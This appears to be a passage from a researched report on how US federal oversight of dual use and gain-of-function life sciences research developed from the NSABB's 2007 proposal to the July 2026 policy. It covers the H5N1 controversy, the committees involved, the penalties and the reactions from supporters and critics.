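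However, according to Rappert, nearly one in six respondents to a 2007 survey had changed their research in some way because they worried that it might help bioterrorists. Some had changed what they worked on, and others had changed whom they worked with or how they communicated their results. The National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had asked AAAS members with an interest in the life sciences about their experience of dual use research, and they published the results in 2009.

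Only 16 percent of the people surveyed completed the questionnaire, and those who had worried about misuse were probably more likely to respond. But even if no one else had ever changed anything because of such concerns, the respondents who had would still be between 2 and 3 percent of everyone asked. That percentage cannot be compared directly with the journals' figures, which are counts of manuscripts rather than people, but it suggests that scientists were acting on concerns that no formal review recorded.

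Advocates of self-identification could take this as good news, because it means some scientists notice risks without being told to. But these scientists were deciding alone. Some may have given up useful work over a remote danger, and others may have made only a token change to a project that needed a proper review. A committee could have helped in both cases if the scientist had brought the project to it.

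### Committees, costs and the universities' reply

Participants at the April roundtable said that IBCs had traditionally had no expertise in biosecurity. Institutions with military or biodefence projects might cope with the reviews, but others might be completely unprepared or have no IBC. The board said that these institutions could bring in temporary members or use another institution's committee. Some participants preferred regional committees, which would have spared small institutions the expense and applied the criterion more evenly. A regional committee would also get more practice, because it would see more cases in a year than a single university would.

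Research officers from leading universities told Imperiale that they were worried about an "unfunded mandate", a federal requirement with no federal money to pay for it, rather than about academic freedom or limits on publication. Each institution would have to build and staff a review system that might handle only a few cases a year. In response, the board recommended using existing committees and said the government should make sure institutions had enough resources. Stuart Levy wanted to reassure institutions that the system would cost them nothing extra, but the advisory board had no money to cover their expenses.

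On 15 July 2008, six organisations representing scientists, medical schools and universities sent Kasper a joint letter. AAAS, AAMC, AAU, COGR, FASEB and NASULGC (2008) praised the board's principles for communicating research and endorsed earlier comments by FASEB and working scientists. They were much less happy with the oversight system. They counted more than a dozen kinds of responsibility it would give institutions, with no directions for carrying them out. The board had also recommended penalties for noncompliance without explaining what would count as compliance.

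Their most important objection was to how a review would begin. It is clear whether a project uses animals, human subjects or recombinant DNA and therefore needs a committee's attention, but whether it is "of concern" is a matter of interpretation. The organisations predicted that scientists who feared liability would either drop worthwhile research or report far too much of it, and warned that the vague criterion could also lead to far too little reporting.

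Pearson had said much the same in April 2007, though he wanted stricter oversight and the universities wanted a lighter burden. Since their aims were opposed, the fault they both found is probably real. But a clear trigger can also miss research that should be reviewed. Robert Cook-Deegan of the south-eastern biodefence centre told the board about a student project at Duke University that used a microorganism and should have gone to the IBC. Everyone had understood the rule, but the project never went to the IBC because it involved no recombinant DNA.

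The six organisations also feared that the government might restrict findings after the fact, and they preferred to keep formal classification as the only means of controlling results. They asked the government to go through federal rulemaking before implementing any of the framework. Rulemaking would have produced binding rules, but it would also have required officials to publish a draft and take comments.

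The government was slow to respond to the framework. In February 2008, Kenneth Staley of the White House Homeland Security Council told the board that the health department had reviewed it and that other departments now had it. According to Rappert, there was still no official response in late 2011. The delay also held up the education that self-identification depended on. At the February 2008 meeting, Michael Osterholm and other members said they were reluctant to do more outreach until the government had decided on its policy. Barry Erlick said that scientists kept asking him, "What are you going to do to us?!" He had stopped answering questions about the details.

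## 2011 to 2026: how federal policy adopted and then changed the proposal

The government had still not responded to the board's framework when two manuscripts on H5N1 bird flu reached the White House in 2011. H5N1 had worried health officials since 1997, when people in Hong Kong caught it from live poultry. That outbreak was deadly, but GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *High Risk Research* (2026) that there was no evidence that the virus passed from person to person. The manuscripts described genetically modified H5N1 that might spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as stand-ins for people.

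Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo, had written one paper for *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had written the other for *Science*. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, had paid for both studies.

Under the 2007 plan, the two scientists would have assessed the work before starting it. Instead, the National Security Staff at the White House saw the finished manuscripts and took its concerns to the health department, which asked the NSABB for advice. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge, argued in *H5N1* that the research had clearly fallen within the board's seven categories from early on, and that someone should have raised the security questions during its design, conduct and review. Ehrlich called this a failure but did not divide the blame between the investigators, their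 institutions and the funder, or describe what each had done.

On 20 December 2011, the board recommended that the papers report their general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The researchers revised their manuscripts, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. By then it had also heard from the Dutch and Japanese governments. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's.

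No government policy yet required anyone to follow the 2007 framework, so the episode was not a fair test of it. It does show how hard the judgement is even at the end of a project. After the board had spent hundreds of hours on finished manuscripts, a third of the members voting still opposed publishing one of them. Ehrlich thought the board had served badly as a referee and wanted an independent presidential commission to replace it. She objected in particular to letting a funding agency participate fully in discussing research it had paid for, because the agency had an interest in publication. The director of the institute that funded both studies had been a non-voting member of the board.

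### Fifteen agents

The government issued its first policy on DURC at the end of the first day of the March 2012 meeting. The policy kept the board's term and a list of seven experimental effects, but applied them to only 15 named agents and toxins. To count as DURC, a project had to involve one of the 15, be reasonably likely to produce one of the seven effects, and meet the definition. Funding agencies had to check the projects they supported for DURC and report how many they found to the White House twice a year.

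A second policy, in September 2014, gave universities and other institutions their own duties. Any institution that received federal life sciences money and worked with the listed agents had to set up an institutional review entity. It could use its existing biosafety committee for this, as the board had suggested. Scientists first checked their own projects, then referred them to the review entity.

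The 2014 definition, which GAO reproduces, is close to the board's criterion. It still depends on what scientists can reasonably anticipate and what someone could directly misapply. However, it requires the threat to be "significant" and have "broad potential consequences", conditions the board had intended but stated only in its explanations. It also restores national security, which the board had kept out of its list of threatened things.

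The list of agents made the first step much easier, because colleagues who disagree about whether a finding is dangerous will rarely disagree about whether they are working with Ebola virus. But the list also left gaps, which the board had tried to avoid with its general criterion. Mousepox was not among the 15 agents, so the Australian study would have fallen outside both policies.

The amount of DURC these policies found is not publicly known. NIH officials told GAO that from December 2017 to June 2024 the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents. These projects had met only the first of the three conditions for DURC, so the figures do not show how much DURC the agency supported. Many projects also lasted several years, so adding the yearly figures would count some projects more than once. Two other parts of the health department, the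 Food and Drug Administration and the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), said that as of December 2024 they had funded no DURC.

The 2012 policy required agencies to count the projects that met the full definition. The health department's agencies sent the White House a report in December 2024 but did not publish the results. GAO recommended that the department share more about its reviews, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed. A published total would not have shown whether the board was right in 2007 to expect few cases, because agencies did not have to look beyond the 15 agents.

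### From misused results to dangerous pathogens

Meanwhile, the government was building a separate system for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Much of this work raises no special concern. In autumn 2014, the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The NSABB advised in 2016 that extra oversight was needed for the small subset of gain-of-function research that could produce pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. In 2017, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy recommended that departments review such projects before funding them. By July 2025, NIH had referred four projects to the health department for this review. Three became acceptable after changes, and the department did not fund the fourth.

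The 2007 criterion had left laboratory accidents to the safety rules. That separation makes less sense for a virus that could cause a pandemic, because it would be just as dangerous if it escaped by accident as if someone released it on purpose. The new reviews therefore covered both accidents and misuse.

In January 2023, the board recommended merging the two systems and removing "directly misapplied" from the definition of DURC, because the phrase might exclude serious threats, including accidental ones. It also wanted DURC review to cover work that might produce one of the seven effects with any human, animal or plant pathogen, instead of just the 15 listed agents.

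Lowen, Casadevall and colleagues (2023), in *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, accepted the merger and the removal of "directly misapplied", but worried about the wider scope. Michael Imperiale, who had been on the board in 2008, was one of the editorial's seven signatories. The group called "reasonably anticipated" vague and subjective, and noted that scientists only partly understand what determines transmission and virulence, even in the best-studied pathogens. They expected institutions without a list of agents to reach inconsistent decisions and delay routine, low-risk work. They also concluded from the H5N1 papers that review at publication comes too late and that oversight should concentrate on the start of a project.

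The White House science office combined the two systems in a May 2024 policy and gave agencies a year to prepare for it. On 5 May 2025, before the policy had had time to work, the White House issued Executive Order 14292. The order required the office to revise or replace the policy and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

NIH carried out the suspension in June 2025. Its notice, as quoted by the University of Maine, defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". NIH ended support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, suspended support for the rest, and told grant holders to review their ongoing research.

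| | What it covers | Who identifies it first | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 proposal | Any life sciences research that meets the criterion | The PI | Penalties recommended but not specified |
| 2012 policy | Seven effects, 15 agents and toxins | Funding agencies | No separate penalty for scientists |
| 2014 policy | The same effects and agents | The PI, then the institution's committee | Possible loss of federal funding |
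| 2024 policy | DURC and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | The PI, then the institution's committee | Possible loss of federal funding |
| 2025 order | Dangerous gain-of-function research | Under NIH's notice, grant holders | Up to five years without federal life sciences funds |
| 2026 policy | Seven outcomes, any biological agent, if the consequences could be serious; some foreign research | The PI, in a written attestation | Up to five years without federal life sciences funds |

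### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research anywhere, and for life sciences research in countries of concern or by foreign institutions and individuals of concern. Other research abroad can receive federal funding if it meets U.S. oversight standards.

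Research is DGOF if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes with a biological agent, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes are the board's 2007 categories, lightly edited. Those on drug resistance and detection, on spread, and on host range are nearly unchanged. The list no longer mentions toxins, but only because the definition of a biological agent now includes them.

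Other, more important edits changed which experiments are covered. The 2007 category on immunity exempted work with a clinical or agricultural justification, but the 2026 version does not. A team like the mousepox researchers could therefore no longer cite pest control to fall outside the category. The outcome on host susceptibility, however, now refers to susceptibility to the agent under study, so an experiment that only makes mice more sensitive to radiation no longer fits.

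The 2007 list also included making a novel agent, while the 2026 list mentions only eradicated or extinct ones. A new microbe could still qualify under another outcome, but most of the others describe changes, such as "enhancing" harm or "increasing" transmissibility, and a new microbe has no earlier version to compare it with. A footnote places one special case, mirror organisms, under harmful consequences. Mirror organisms would be made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in known life, and existing organisms would have no immune defences against them, according to a notice in the Pandora Report (2026).

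The greater change is in the list's purpose, which in 2007 was only to prompt careful thought. In 2026, a project that fits one of the seven outcomes is barred from funding if it could also have significant negative societal consequences, such as a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system or trade losses in an important farm commodity. An "information hazard" can also count as such a consequence, which preserves some of the 2007 concern with published knowledge, but the ban can apply even if nobody foresees deliberate misuse.

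Under the new policy, a laboratory could not receive federal money to make seasonal influenza as deadly as the 1918 strain, whereas the 2007 proposal would have let it argue its case to a committee. The two H5N1 studies would probably be ineligible too, although the board eventually recommended publishing both.

### Attestations, audits and penalties

PIs still make the first judgement, but they must now put it in writing before applying for federal funds. Ehrlich had suggested a similar attestation in 2014. The institution must confirm that the PI's attestation is correct, and a designated official certifies the application. Institutions must also train researchers every year and keep a record of who accepts the policy.

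If a PI thinks a project might be DGOF, the PI and the institution's committee first analyze its risks and benefits. This committee, again called an institutional review entity, must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If an agency is considering funding the project, the PI and the committee prepare a fuller assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. A single national body then decides whether the work meets the definition of DGOF and makes a recommendation to the agency, normally within 90 days. Officials can request a faster review during a declared emergency or when the research is critical to national security.

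The policy calls this body an "independent third-party review body". Federal agencies set it up and officials can sit on it, so it is more independent of the applicants than of the government. Its members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest, and it must report publicly each year on its recommendations. The health department's earlier reviews gave outsiders much less information.

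Federal agencies must now check the attestation for every life sciences proposal they consider funding and look for cases that the PI and the institution missed, so review no longer depends only on what PIs flag. The national body may also audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year. No minimum is set, and even a 25 percent sample would miss most wrong attestations. The agencies' check of every proposal could find more, if they have enough skilled staff.

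Scientists must keep reassessing their work after funding begins. If a project may have become DGOF, the PI must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that violate the policy can lose their current funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences funds for up to five years. These penalties apply both to deliberately false attestations and to a failure to "recognize and report" unanticipated DGOF research, so an honest scientist who misjudged a surprising result could be at risk. Funding agreements must also make compliance "material" to federal payments, a term from the law on false claims against the government. This can expose institutions to further penalties under that law.

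The funding ban does not cover privately funded research, and according to the policy, stopping all DGOF research would require new legislation. But an institution that receives federal life sciences funding must evaluate all its research in the field, whoever pays for it, and report non-federally funded DGOF and potential DGOF projects every year. The policy only encourages laboratories without federal funds to follow similar procedures, though failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal funding.

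Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, remains eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to make an agent designed this way and the work would be DGOF or potentially DGOF. The White House science office will also convene a group to monitor developments that involve both biology and artificial intelligence.

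### Supporters and critics

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition on DGOF research. In a newspaper article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), he argued that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders should be accountable for reporting them. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's web page introducing the policy, described the earlier policies as complex and subjective, and said that a single clear standard and a public-facing review body would help restore trust in science.

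The American Society for Microbiology replied that the policy defined its prohibited categories broadly and that shutting down such research "will impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the effort to hold other countries to American standards. But he told CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that at home the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. Infectious disease experts gave a similar warning about preparedness in an article by Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*

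The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or defences against biological weapons, and assessors are instructed in a footnote to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to them. This answers part of the criticism, but researchers studying how a virus might evolve may still struggle to show that their work will lead to a vaccine, because basic research often comes years before any product.

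Evidence about the benefits and harms of this research is limited. In the literature it reviewed, GAO found that gain-of-function research of concern had improved knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread. It found no broad agreement on how far the research had led directly to vaccines or treatments. None of GAO's written sources identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from the research. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said the research could pose safety and security risks, and one of the eight believed it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". Others considered a laboratory accident possible without ruling out a natural origin.

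According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation feared that the new rules' vague language would make it harder to tell which studies the government would support.

The policy leaves unclear what it bans and how it treats borderline work. Its definition of "has the potential" gives more guidance than the board's "reasonably anticipated", because it covers only outcomes that experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood" and excludes those that are merely possible. But the ban depends on a "substantial risk", which the policy does not define. Potential DGOF research can receive funding after review if the PI follows an approved risk mitigation plan, yet the definition of such a plan states that the plan is not a way to allow potential DGOF research.

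### Waiting for the guidance

Agencies were supposed to answer such questions in their own guidance. The national review body was due within 90 days of the policy, by about 18 October 2026, and guidance for institutions within 120 days, by about 17 November. The timetable is not entirely clear either, because the policy elsewhere gives agencies 180 days to issue implementation guidance.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice released on 28 July, kept research already flagged as potential DGOF on hold until both the guidance and the review body were in place. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed that research as paused in early September. By early December, the government had apparently not publicly announced the review body or final agency guidance, although both earlier deadlines had passed.

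Some specialists had started drafting advice themselves. In September, David Gillum of Arizona State University and Rebecca Moritz asked scientists and research administrators to comment on a white paper about implementing the policy and to point out where federal guidance needed to be clearer.

NIH was also preparing to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines, on which both the Fink committee and the board had modelled their plans. In a draft released on 19 August, NIH (2026) proposed extending the guidelines to all biohazards, strengthening the role of IBCs and reducing the burden on low-risk research. The comment period closed on 19 October. Institutions have until about 16 January 2027 to set up the review committees that the July policy requires.
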